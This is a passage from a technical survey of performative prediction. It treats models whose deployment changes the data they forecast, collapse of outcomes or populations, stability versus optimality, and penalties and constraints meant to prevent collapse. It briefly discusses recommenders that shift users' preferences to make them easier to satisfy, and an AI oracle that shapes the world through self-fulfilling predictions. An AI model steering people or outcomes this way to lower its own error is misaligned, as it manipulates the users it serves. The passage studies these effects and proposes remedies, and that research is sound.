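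Some related evidence comes from language models. Wang and colleagues (2026), cited in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), found that repeated retraining on synthetic data with feedback from deployment can amplify a bias in preferences. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted a central authority, also played by the model. The authority summarised everyone's beliefs, and the people updated their own in response. On one topic, opinions began in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. Much of this convergence follows from the design, since everyone was told to trust the same summary to some degree.

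Qiu and colleagues also analysed real conversations between people and GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. A new release can change who uses a model and what they use it for, so the drops are hard to attribute to feedback. Even if feedback caused them, they wouldn't show that the models were reducing their own prediction error.

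*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates two years of monthly retraining for eight recommendation algorithms, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. It varies how often users follow a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. Each user's choices became more concentrated on a few items over time, even when nobody followed the recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulated users draw many of their own choices from items they have chosen before, which encourages repetition.

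The recommenders sometimes made users more alike. In the Amazon simulation, the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled under three of the algorithms when users went from never following recommendations to always following them. In the Last.fm simulation, it rose by at most about 15%, and under one algorithm it fell slightly. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Last.fm's much larger and more fragmented catalogue. The algorithms learn from past choices and don't compare the populations that different models would produce, so any narrowing is a side effect of retraining.

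Two field experiments studied real users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, examined a short-video platform's campaign to remind people to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The recommender had learned from behaviour during the campaign and reinforced late-night viewing. This is good evidence that feedback loops operate on real platforms, but it concerns how much people watched, so it doesn't show whether their behaviour became more uniform.

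In the other experiment, viewing broadened instead of narrowing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared two groups drawn from more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements lowered a standard index of concentration by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, and users played 1.2% more distinct titles. Viewing moved from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones.

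Netflix had tested each change individually, so it was choosing between recommenders partly by how users responded to them. Such comparisons can reward steering, but in this case they coincided with more varied viewing. However, Netflix optimises for engagement signals, such as plays and ratings, which a recommender can raise by finding more titles that people like. A system that minimised prediction error would have a different incentive. Aridor and colleagues also measured the variety of viewing, not its predictability, and viewing across the whole platform can become more varied while each person's choices become easier to predict.

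## Does requiring stability instead of optimality prevent collapse?

A developer who wants to avoid a degenerate optimum could settle for a stable model instead of an optimal one. Retraining compares models on data that already exist, so it doesn't reward a model for how deploying it would change the data.

In the coin model, the slope of the performative risk has two parts:

−2(μ + εθ − θ) − 2εθ.

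The first part is the effect of changing the forecast while the coin stays as it is, and the second is the effect of the coin's response. A stable model only has to make the first part zero, so it generally differs from the optimum.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to distinguish optimal models from stable ones. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the developer moves first and anticipates the population's response. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which the developer chooses the best reply to the population's current behaviour.

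Requiring stability undoes the damage in the drug example. With a baseline cure rate of 60% and a response strength of 0.5, the optimal forecast is 100% and the actual cure rate is 80%. A company that keeps refitting its forecast to the observed cure rate would announce 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and converge to the 60% baseline. With a baseline of 49%, the optimal forecast of 0% halves the cure rate, while the stable forecast of 49% leaves it unchanged.

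Retraining works here because the optimal forecast is still wrong after it has affected the outcome, so it doesn't match the new data. When a model correctly predicts the collapse it causes, its predictions match the new data and retraining has no error to correct.

### Why a perfect score is always stable

Suppose that the loss is never negative and that model θ has a performative risk of zero. If we score any other model θ′ on the data that θ produces, then

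Risk(θ′, D(θ)) ≥ 0 = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

No other model does better on those data, so θ is stable. The proof doesn't depend on how the population responds or which models are available, and it covers all three kinds of collapse.

Requiring approximate stability doesn't rule out a nearly complete collapse either. Under Farina and Perdomo's definition, a model is approximately stable if no other model beats it by more than a small tolerance on the data its deployment produces. A model with a performative risk of 0.01 always meets a tolerance of 0.01, because no other model can have a loss below zero.

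The earlier split of risk into entropy and divergence explains why. If the available models can express any forecast and the loss is strictly proper, a model is stable exactly when its divergence is zero. Stability does not restrict the entropy, so the outcome may be as uncertain as a fair coin flip or completely certain.

Retraining can also cause a collapse without any reward for steering. In the coin model with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, each refit replaces θ with 0.1 + 0.8θ. The only fixed point is θ = 1/2, where the outcome is certain. A developer who starts from the best fit to baseline data, 0.1, gets 0.18, then 0.244, and after ten rounds about 0.457, when the true probability at X = 1 is about 0.97. Retraining also converges to the degenerate optimum from θ = −0.2, where following the slope of the performative risk led away from it. Each refit only matches the model to a coin that the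 previous model made more predictable, and deploying the new model then changes the coin again.

This example meets the conditions of the best-known guarantee for retraining, yet its only stable model is the collapsed one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point when the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, the ratio of the loss's curvature to its smoothness in the data. For squared loss in the coin model, that ratio is 1, and ε is below 1.

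In the price example, requiring stability may not narrow the choice of θ at all. The price rises follow a normal distribution with mean aθ and standard deviation σ(1 − θ). When a = 1, the mean always equals the forecast, so the best fit to the data is the forecast already in use. Every θ from 0 to 1 is therefore stable, including θ = 0, which keeps all the variance, and θ = 1, which removes it.

When a is below 1, each refit multiplies the forecast by a, so only θ = 0 is stable. If a = 0.5, the optimal forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.4, then 0.2, and the spread of price rises returns to its original level. Requiring stability therefore prevents the partial collapses in this example but still allows the complete one.

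With a = 1 and finite samples, retraining drifts away from its starting point. Each refit misses the true average by a random amount proportional to the remaining spread. Misses in either direction are about equally likely, but their effects on the spread multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves it 1% smaller. Over time the spread shrinks towards zero, but slowly. If σ = 1, the first forecast is 0 and each round uses 100 firms, the standard deviation takes on the order of 1,000 rounds to fall below 1% of its original value in more than half of runs.

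### Several predictions can come true

If an outcome is bounded and responds continuously to a public forecast, at least one forecast comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon proved it for election polls.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find that forecast, the forecaster has to know exactly how the outcome responds to it, including how far people will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, shows that under uncertainty, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

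The theorem also does not determine how many correct forecasts there are, because the curve of outcomes against forecasts can meet the diagonal more than once. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the true probability that the last one produced, a first forecast of 55% eventually leads to 10%, and a first forecast of 65% leads to 90%. The forecast of 60% is also a fixed point, but the curve is steeper than the diagonal there, so any small deviation from 60% grows with each update.

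The newspaper's first guess therefore determines whether a run is unlikely or almost certain. Both forecasts are stable and have the same Brier score, so neither criterion favours the better result. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction in general allows more than one stable point.

Palacio-Vera's model helps to show which populations have stable collapses. It contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do to avoid traffic jams. If every depositor withdraws exactly when most others are forecast to, then a forecast of a complete run comes true, as does a forecast of no run, and both are full collapses with zero loss. If hermits are told that everyone will take one road, they all take another, so a forecast of unanimity can't be correct. Palacio-Vera finds that a correct public forecast can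 exist among trackers even when no correct private one does, provided they fully believe it.

The essay *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers an AI oracle, a system that makes predictions and can influence the world through them. It suggests that restricting an oracle to self-fulfilling predictions could make it safer if there is only one such prediction and it is safe, or if a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe. Both conditions depend on the whole set of self-fulfilling predictions, so a developer can't establish them by checking that the model is stable.

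### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The stable models discussed so far sometimes made outcomes too predictable. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* describes the opposite problem, where a model can pass very demanding accuracy checks while predicting almost nothing.

The setting is one where a forecast p can change a person's outcome y but not their features x. The predictor may be randomised, so two people with the same features can get different forecasts. Perdomo calls it performatively multicalibrated if, for every test function c in a chosen collection,

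|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance and the average is over outcomes that the predictor itself has influenced. Each test gives different weights to the errors y − p. If the only test is c = 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which is the property that the 1954 theorem guarantees. A test that equals 1 for rural pupils with a forecast of 70%, and 0 for everyone else, checks whether 70% of those pupils have the outcome. If the collection contains every bounded test and the tolerance is zero, the forecast must equal the true probability for essentially everyone.

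For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability, which requires that a set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. A predictor can therefore appear only to describe the population even when its forecasts are changing that population.

Perdomo proves that such predictors always exist, and that developers can find them efficiently for many useful collections of tests, even if outcomes jump when a forecast crosses a threshold. The developer runs an online algorithm, which makes a forecast for each new case and then updates based on the result. One such algorithm, K29, uses past errors on similar cases with similar forecasts to choose a forecast at which overestimates and underestimates balance. After n cases, the final predictor picks one of the n earlier prediction rules at random for each forecast, and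 its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The link to stability is a short piece of algebra. Let h(x) be the forecast of any competing model. Then

(y − h)² − (y − p)² = (p − h)² + 2(p − h)(y − p).

If the predictor passes the tests c = p and c = h exactly, the last term averages to zero. The remaining term is a square, so the competitor's squared error on these data can't be lower than the predictor's. A predictor that passes these tests for every competitor is therefore stable. Perdomo proves a version that allows for small calibration errors and concludes that online calibration algorithms naturally lead to stability rather than optimality.

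Perdomo then constructs a population in which this gives a poor result. There are no features. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right, but a predictor that outputs 0.5 or a number just above it with equal probability is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected squared error |
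|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.1925 |
| 0.5 or just above, at random | about 0.5 | about 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.1925 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The randomised predictor can be made arbitrarily close to passing every test that varies continuously with the forecast. A test that jumps at one half could still detect that each forecast is off by 0.01. The predictor's squared error is nevertheless about 0.25, essentially the highest of any forecast here, and it explains none of the variance in outcomes. Miller and colleagues' example of a stable model with the highest possible risk used an artificial loss, whereas this example uses ordinary squared error.

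Ordinary retraining also moves towards the worst forecasts in this population. If a developer starts with a forecast of 0, refitting gives 0.01, then 0.02, and so on. After 50 rounds the forecast reaches 0.5, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.51. The expected squared error has risen from 0.01 to 0.25.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer the data as well as forecast accurately. This is correct as a claim about squared error, but the two best forecasts lead to opposite outcomes. If the event is a pupil dropping out, a forecast of 0 leads to 1 dropout in every 100 pupils, and a forecast of 1 leads to 99. Both forecasts have the same error, so a developer who steers only to lower the error has no reason to prefer the first.

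Under the stable predictor, about half of the pupils drop out, which is far worse than under one optimum and far better than under the other. The predictor avoids collapse but scores badly because it leaves the outcome uncertain. Perdomo deliberately compares the predictors on accuracy alone, and says elsewhere in the paper that the choice of loss should reflect the broader goals of prediction.

### Stable models that lose a group

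Stability also allows population collapse. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example. Everyone in group a has the value 1, everyone in group b has the value 0, and the model must predict one number for both. Group a starts with 70% of the population. After each round, the less accurately predicted group's share falls by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' squared errors, and the other group's share rises by the same amount.

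The best single prediction equals group a's share, so the first model predicts 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 for group a and 0.49 for group b, and group a's share rises to 74%. If the developer refits to the current population each round, the share then rises to 79%, 85%, 91% and 99.8%, and group b disappears in the sixth round. The model then predicts 1, has zero error, and is stable.

The retraining procedure fitted the model to the people who were there, without comparing populations or searching for one that was easier to predict. The majority's influence on the fit drove the minority away. If group b had started with 70%, group a would have disappeared instead. An exactly even split also persists under retraining, with a squared error of 0.25, but any small imbalance grows. The example is stark because the model must use one number for both groups. A model that could tell them apart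 would predict both perfectly, so nobody would have a reason to leave.

A second example from Jin and colleagues has fixed group sizes but unequal errors. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people are qualified if their original score is at least 0.5. They can raise their scores to pass the model's threshold, by 0.2 times the threshold in group a but only 0.01 times the threshold in group b. Retraining raises the threshold to 0.625, where it stabilises. At that point, group a's scores have risen by 0.125, so the model classifies all of its members correctly. In group b, the model rejects nearly a quarter of the qualified members, so its accuracy is only 88%. Neither group has collapsed, but all of the stable model's errors are in group b, whose members were less able to raise their scores.

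The usual remedies for unfairness are to penalise the difference between the groups' losses or to give more weight to the worse-off group. Jin and colleagues find that either can stop retraining from converging, and they propose other fairness mechanisms designed to keep it stable.

### Finding a stable model

Even when a harmless stable model exists, it can be hard to find. The difficulty depends on ρ = εβ/γ, which measures how strongly the data respond to the model relative to the curvature of the loss. When ρ is below 1, retraining converges. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm for either problem. The result holds even with squared loss and a population that responds linearly.

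Stable points are hard to find when a model has many parameters. With one parameter and a continuous response, a developer could find one by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. A developer could also add a penalty that increases the loss's curvature enough to bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful equilibria.

Randomising avoids the problem. Farina and Perdomo study algorithms with no regret, meaning that over time their average loss is no higher than that of the best single model on the same data. A developer runs such an algorithm, keeps every model it deployed, and then picks one at random for each new prediction. This mixture is approximately stable however the population responds, because no regret means that no single model would do much better on the data the mixture produced.

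The first version of this method could require a very large number of deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces that number to roughly d log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the tolerance. Making the tolerance ten times smaller therefore adds deployments roughly in proportion to d, instead of multiplying the total. This matters to a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. When ρ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the resulting mixture to get a single stable model.

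These results make stability much easier to achieve, but they don't exclude collapse. The proof about perfect scores also applies to mixtures, since no single model can have a loss below zero. Farina and Perdomo also extend their guarantee to populations with memory, such as Jin and colleagues' two groups. In that example, once group b has gone, every further prediction has zero error, so the average loss approaches zero and the sequence of models counts as stable.

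A mixture can even make a collapse harder to notice. Suppose again that depositors do whatever a newspaper forecasts. If the newspaper picks between "certain run" and "no run" at random each day, it is always right, so its mixture of forecasts is stable. The outcomes in its pooled records look like tosses of a fair coin, as in the earlier threshold example. Someone would have to look at the outcomes under each forecast separately to see that each forecast removed all the uncertainty.

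## Which penalties and constraints on the induced data prevent collapse?

Stability doesn't limit how predictable the outcome becomes, so a developer who wants to rule out collapse has to add a penalty or constraint to the objective. The standard penalty in machine learning limits the size of the model's parameters, but that doesn't always keep the data from collapsing.

### Penalties on the model's parameters

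A ridge penalty adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is a reference model, often zero, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Perdomo and colleagues use one to give the loss the curvature that retraining needs to converge. If the sensitivity ε is below 1 and some regularity conditions hold, a suitable weight makes retraining converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times √ε/(1 − ε). This bound does not protect against collapse, because if a collapsed population has the lowest risk, it only guarantees a risk nearly as low.

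A penalty on parameters can even cause a collapse. In the earlier study-time example, the prediction θx always equals the average outcome, so every θ is stable under retraining. If we take x = 1 and add 0.25θ² to the squared error, each refit multiplies θ by 1/1.25, or 0.8. Average study time then falls by a fifth every round. It reaches 11% of its original level after ten rounds and continues towards zero, where nobody studies.

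In that example, the penalty pulls θ towards zero, which is where the collapse is. When the collapse is far from zero, the same penalty works against it. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, study linear regression where deploying a model changes how strongly each feature affects the outcome. With a single feature of variance 1, the outcome is

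y = kx + bθx + noise,

where k is the feature's effect before deployment and b is the strength of the response. Retraining with a penalty of λθ² converges to k/(1 + λ − b). If k = 1 and b = 0.5, retraining without a penalty doubles the estimated effect to 2, and a weight of 0.5 brings it back to 1.

With many features, the best weight is roughly proportional to the average response strength, and it is negative when people's responses weaken existing trends. If the response differs between features, a single weight can't cancel it, so some error remains.

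Cyffers and colleagues define the "best" weight as the one with the lowest error on the baseline distribution, D(0). They test on D(0) partly to guard against collapse, since a model could lower its risk on the induced data by collapsing them. In their setting, though, the noise has the same variance under every model, so no model can make the outcome certain. They use the ridge penalty to correct for the way retraining exaggerates existing trends, not to prevent collapse.

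The penalty prevents collapse in the coin model with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.8. With a penalty weight of 0.8, retraining stops at θ = 0.1 instead of 1/2, and the probability of Y = 1 at X = 1 is 0.68 instead of 1. But the model's forecast at X = 1 is 0.6, which is 0.08 too low for the population it has produced.

### Robust training around the induced data

Distributionally robust training minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions close to the observed one. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, apply it to models that change their own data. In its basic form, the problem is to choose the θ that minimises

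max E[ℓ(z; θ)], over all distributions within a distance ρ of the observed data.

They measure distance by how far one distribution's cases must move to match the other's. They are concerned that a developer sees only a limited, possibly noisy sample. Because the set is centred on the data that θ induces, it moves with the population when the population collapses.

The earlier price example shows the effect. With a = σ = 1, price rises follow a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1 − θ, and the performative risk is (1 − θ)². Suppose that an adversary may move the outcomes by a root-mean-square distance of up to r. The worst it can do is push every outcome directly away from the forecast, which gives a robust risk of

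(1 − θ + r)².

The robust risk is still lowest at θ = 1, where the data collapse completely. With r = 0.2, it is 1.44 at θ = 0 and 0.04 at θ = 1, so collapse now lowers the risk by 1.4 instead of 1. The adversary increases large errors more than small ones, so robustness raises the risk of the noisy population more than that of the collapsed one.

Wang and colleagues also let the size of the set depend on the model, so a developer could enlarge the set as the spread shrinks. In the price example, setting r = θ makes the robust risk equal to 1 for every forecast. But this would amount to a penalty on the induced data, and the developer would need to know how the data respond to θ.

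### A floor on uncertainty

The most direct constraint on the data is a minimum level of uncertainty:

E[v(X)] ≥ v_min, with X drawn from D(θ),

where v(x) is again the conditional variance of the outcome. For the logarithmic loss, we would use the average conditional entropy instead. In the price example, a floor of 0.25 limits θ to at most 0.5, and the optimal forecast is exactly 0.5. Whoever sets the floor therefore decides how far the collapse goes.

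The floor has to apply to the conditional variance of Y. In the collapsed coin model, the total variance of Y is still 0.25, the highest possible, so a floor on total variance would not prevent the collapse.

A floor on the average variance can also be met while part of the population collapses. Suppose everyone's outcome starts with a variance of 0.24 and the floor is 0.12. A model could make outcomes completely predictable for half of the population and as random as a fair coin flip for the other half. The average variance would then be 0.125, which is still above the floor. Separate floors for each group would prevent this if the groups were small enough, but estimating the variance in every small group takes a lot of data.

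The same constraint limits population collapse. In the video platform example, the average variance is 0.04 + 0.21w, where w is the share of erratic viewers, so requiring an average variance of at least 0.1 keeps that share above about 29%.

A softer version, which subtracts λ times the variance from the risk, works badly because no value of λ favours a compromise between complete collapse and maximum noise. In the price example, the objective becomes (1 − λ)(1 − θ)². Complete collapse is still optimal when λ is below 1, the forecast that leaves the most noise is optimal when λ is above 1, and all forecasts tie when λ equals 1.

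A floor on the outcome's variance also blocks improvements that make a good outcome certain. If all pupils have the same chance of graduating, a floor of 0.09 keeps that chance between 10% and 90%. A school that could help everyone graduate would have to let one pupil in ten fail, even though the same floor would allow nine in ten to fail.

### Staying close to a baseline

A distance penalty limits how far the data move from the baseline:

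PR(θ) + λ × distance between D(θ) and D(0).

The result depends on how we measure distance. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average squared distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions, it is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. In the price example the baseline has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so both differences equal θ, and the objective is

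(1 − θ)² + 2λθ².

Setting the slope to zero gives θ = 1/(1 + 2λ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(D(θ)‖D(0)), is the average logarithm of how much more likely each case is under D(θ) than under D(0), with cases drawn from D(θ). If we write s = 1 − θ for the standard deviation, it equals s² − s − ln s here. The objective is then

s² + λ(s² − s − ln s),

and its slope is zero when 2(1 + λ)s² − λs − λ = 0. The positive solution is

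s = [λ + √(9λ² + 8λ)] / [4(1 + λ)].

| Weight λ | Optimal forecast, Wasserstein | Standard deviation, Wasserstein | Optimal forecast, KL | Standard deviation, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Neither penalty allows a complete collapse here at any positive weight. As s approaches zero, −ln s grows without limit, so the KL penalty on a point mass is infinite. The Wasserstein penalty on a point mass at 1 is only 2λ, but it still prevents complete collapse because the association can adjust its forecast gradually, and near θ = 1 removing the last of the variance barely lowers the risk while the penalty is still rising. If the association could publish only 0 or 1, it would choose 1 under the Wasserstein penalty whenever λ was below 0.5,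 but would choose 0 under the KL penalty at any positive weight.

The KL penalty is infinite at exact collapse, but it still allows near-collapse. At λ = 0.02, it leaves a standard deviation of 0.10, so 99% of the original variance is lost.

For yes-or-no outcomes the KL penalty is weaker, because its value at a point mass is finite. Consider an event that happens with exactly the probability p that the model forecasts, and suppose that the baseline probability is 1/2. Every forecast is accurate, so the performative risk is p(1 − p), which is highest at the baseline and zero at either end. The penalised objective is

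p(1 − p) + λ[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The objective's second derivative is −2 + λ/[p(1 − p)]. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the objective is convex whenever λ is at least 1/2, and the baseline is then optimal. When λ is below 1/2, the baseline is a local maximum, and there are two optima at equal distances on either side of it. At λ = 0.4 the optimal forecasts are about 0.855 and 0.145. At λ = 0.1 they are about 0.99995 and 0.00005, so about one case in 22,000 goes against the forecast.

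The squared Wasserstein distance between two yes-or-no distributions is the absolute difference between their probabilities, so the penalty is λ|p − 1/2|. The threshold is again λ = 1/2, but the optimum now jumps from complete collapse (p = 0 or 1) below the threshold to the baseline above it. A developer who set λ slightly too low would therefore get no protection against collapse.

A distance penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of research on strategic classification, distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement. Switching schools to get a higher class rank doesn't make an applicant better qualified, but studying more does. Both move the data away from the baseline, and the penalty could easily be larger for studying.

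If the baseline is bad, the penalty can be smaller for the worse collapse. In the earlier intensive-care example, 9% of patients survived. The KL divergence from that baseline is 0.094 if everyone dies and 2.41 if everyone survives, so the penalty for certain survival is about 25 times the penalty for certain death.

### Penalising changes in what people want

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a distance penalty for recommenders. They worry that a recommender trained for long-term engagement will change users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, and they built this incentive into their simulation. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, starting near 130°, and users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° or 270°. A recommender that moves preferences towards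 either angle gets more engagement because users become more predictable.

The penalty compares users with two versions of themselves. One keeps its initial preferences. The other develops the preferences it would have had under a recommender that shows random items, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. For each item that a user picks, the training objective adds up three values:

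value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences.

The recommender therefore does well only if its items would also have suited its users as they were before, or as they would otherwise have become. The experiments set both weights to 1 and compare recommenders that maximise immediate engagement with ones that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

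| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one small region. Users liked the recommendations they received, but judged by their original preferences, those recommendations had slightly negative value. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines. Users also remained less predictable, because the randomness of their behaviour depends on their preferences in this simulation.

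Engagement fell by 30%, which a company would probably notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalised recommenders were also trained to produce the gains in the last two columns, so those gains show that training responds to the penalty, but not whether real users would be better off.

The penalty blocks some changes that people would welcome, such as coming to love jazz because a recommender introduced them to it. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They use the natural baseline partly because a system designed to keep everyone's tastes fixed would also be undesirable.

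### Keeping every group in the data

Population collapse calls for a constraint on who remains:

share of group k in D(θ) ≥ s_min, for every group k.

On the video platform, if erratic viewers must make up at least 40% of the audience, the risk can't fall below 0.124 through departures alone. The constraint doesn't prevent the other kinds of collapse, since everyone could stay and become identical. It can also block good changes in the mix of people. For example, a health insurer required to keep a minimum share of smokers would violate the constraint if too many of them quit.

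To meet such a constraint, a developer has to know why people leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, model the size of a group as

N(t + 1) = πN(t) + β,

where π is the fraction of members who stay each round and β is the number of new arrivals. The group settles at β/(1 − π). If two groups each gain 100 users a month, and 90% of one and 60% of the other stay, they settle at 1,000 and 250. A moderate difference in retention has turned equal arrivals into an 80–20 split.

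Zhang and colleagues ask whether common fairness rules prevent this when users leave because of errors. Using the same decision threshold for both groups doesn't prevent it, and neither does equalising their acceptance rates or false positive rates. Under each of these rules, a group whose share starts to fall gets worse predictions each round, the same feedback loop as in the two-group example from Jin and colleagues. Equalising the groups' average losses does keep their shares in line with their arrivals, because it equalises the cause of departure. If people left because of rejections, the developer would have to equalise something else. The experiments simulate departures on both synthetic data and census income records.

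Often a developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses another kind of robust training for this case. It minimises the worst loss over reweighted versions of the data, so cases with high losses count for more. How much reweighting is allowed depends on the smallest group the developer wants to protect. If that group has a share α, a chi-squared distance of (1/α − 1)² is enough to make the robust loss an upper bound on the group's own loss. For a 20% group, the distance is 16.

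In the example from Jin and colleagues, one forecast has to serve a group at 1 and a group at 0, and ordinary retraining drove away the minority. Minimising the loss of the worse-off group instead gives a forecast of 0.5. Both groups then have an error of 0.25, so their shares stay at 70% and 30%. The overall error starts at 0.25 instead of 0.21 and never falls to zero.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share stays above the chosen minimum as long as its loss stays low enough and enough new members arrive. In their simulation, accuracy for the minority fell rapidly in most runs after about 300 rounds of ordinary training. Robust training kept it at about 80%.

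They also paid people to copy out tweets with the help of an autocomplete system, then asked how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. From 1,000 responses, they estimated how the user base would develop. For tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decrease for the majority dialect. These responses are better evidence than an invented retention rule, although nobody could leave the service and the researchers assigned each participant a dialect.

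The harm to the majority can be much larger. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) retrained a linear classifier on synthetic data with an 80% majority, whose members changed their features in response. When this response was weakest, robust training raised accuracy for the minority from 54% to 67% but lowered it for the majority from 89% to 69%. Overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. The researchers had designed the data so that no linear classifier could classify both groups accurately.

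Reweighting helps only while a group is still in the data, because it can't bring back people who have left. It also doesn't penalise a full collapse, because a point mass contains only one kind of case, and a model that predicts that case correctly has zero robust loss.

### Counting the costs and benefits to people

Another option is to penalise the harm that a model does to people and ignore the shape of the data. In strategic classification, the usual measure is social burden. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define it as

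B = E[lowest cost of being accepted | Y = 1],

where Y = 1 means that a person is qualified. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy over a classifier that ignores gaming increases the burden.

Suppose applicants' true chances of repaying a loan are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and looking 25 percentage points more likely to repay costs 1. If the bank accepts everyone who looks at least 50% likely to repay, everyone whose true chance is above 25% gets a loan, and about 69% of the bank's decisions are correct. Raising the threshold to 75% exactly offsets the gaming, and accuracy rises to 75%, the highest possible. But the social burden more than triples, from 0.17 to 0.56. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold between these two, depending on the application.

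Levanon and Rosenfeld added the burden to the training loss in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021). On real credit-card records with simulated responses, a small penalty greatly reduced the burden with little or no loss of accuracy. In other cases the burden can't be reduced much without losing accuracy, as a two-person variant of one of their examples shows. A qualified applicant has a score of 0.1 and an unqualified one has −0.1. Each extra point costs 1, and acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. Only a threshold of about 1.9 or higher keeps the unqualified applicant out, so the qualified one must bear a cost of at least 1.8 to gain 2. Any substantial reduction in the burden would let both in.

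The average can also hide differences between groups. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal true positive rates don't guarantee similar burdens. If a bank wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants in each of two groups, those rejected in one group might need another month of savings to get accepted, while those in the other might need another year.

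A burden penalty discourages a collapse only if the collapse burdens qualified people. If everyone's outcome becomes certain and the model accepts everyone, the burden is zero. The measure also counts all effort as a loss, so it would treat the hours a student spends learning like the fees for a useless certificate.

A welfare term is more general, since it can include benefits as well as costs:

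PR(θ) − λW(θ), where W(θ) = E[w(x)u(x, θ)].

As before, u is a person's benefit and w is the planner's weight. The average must run over the baseline population so that people who leave still count. Rosenfeld and Xu prefer welfare to fairness constraints because a constraint can make benefits equal without making them large. For example, a rule that two groups must repay their loans equally often is satisfied when everyone defaults.

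Suppose the event in the self-fulfilling yes-or-no example is recovery, and the objective includes a benefit of λp. The risk alone is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1, so any positive λ makes certain recovery the unique optimum. The population still collapses, but to the outcome people want.

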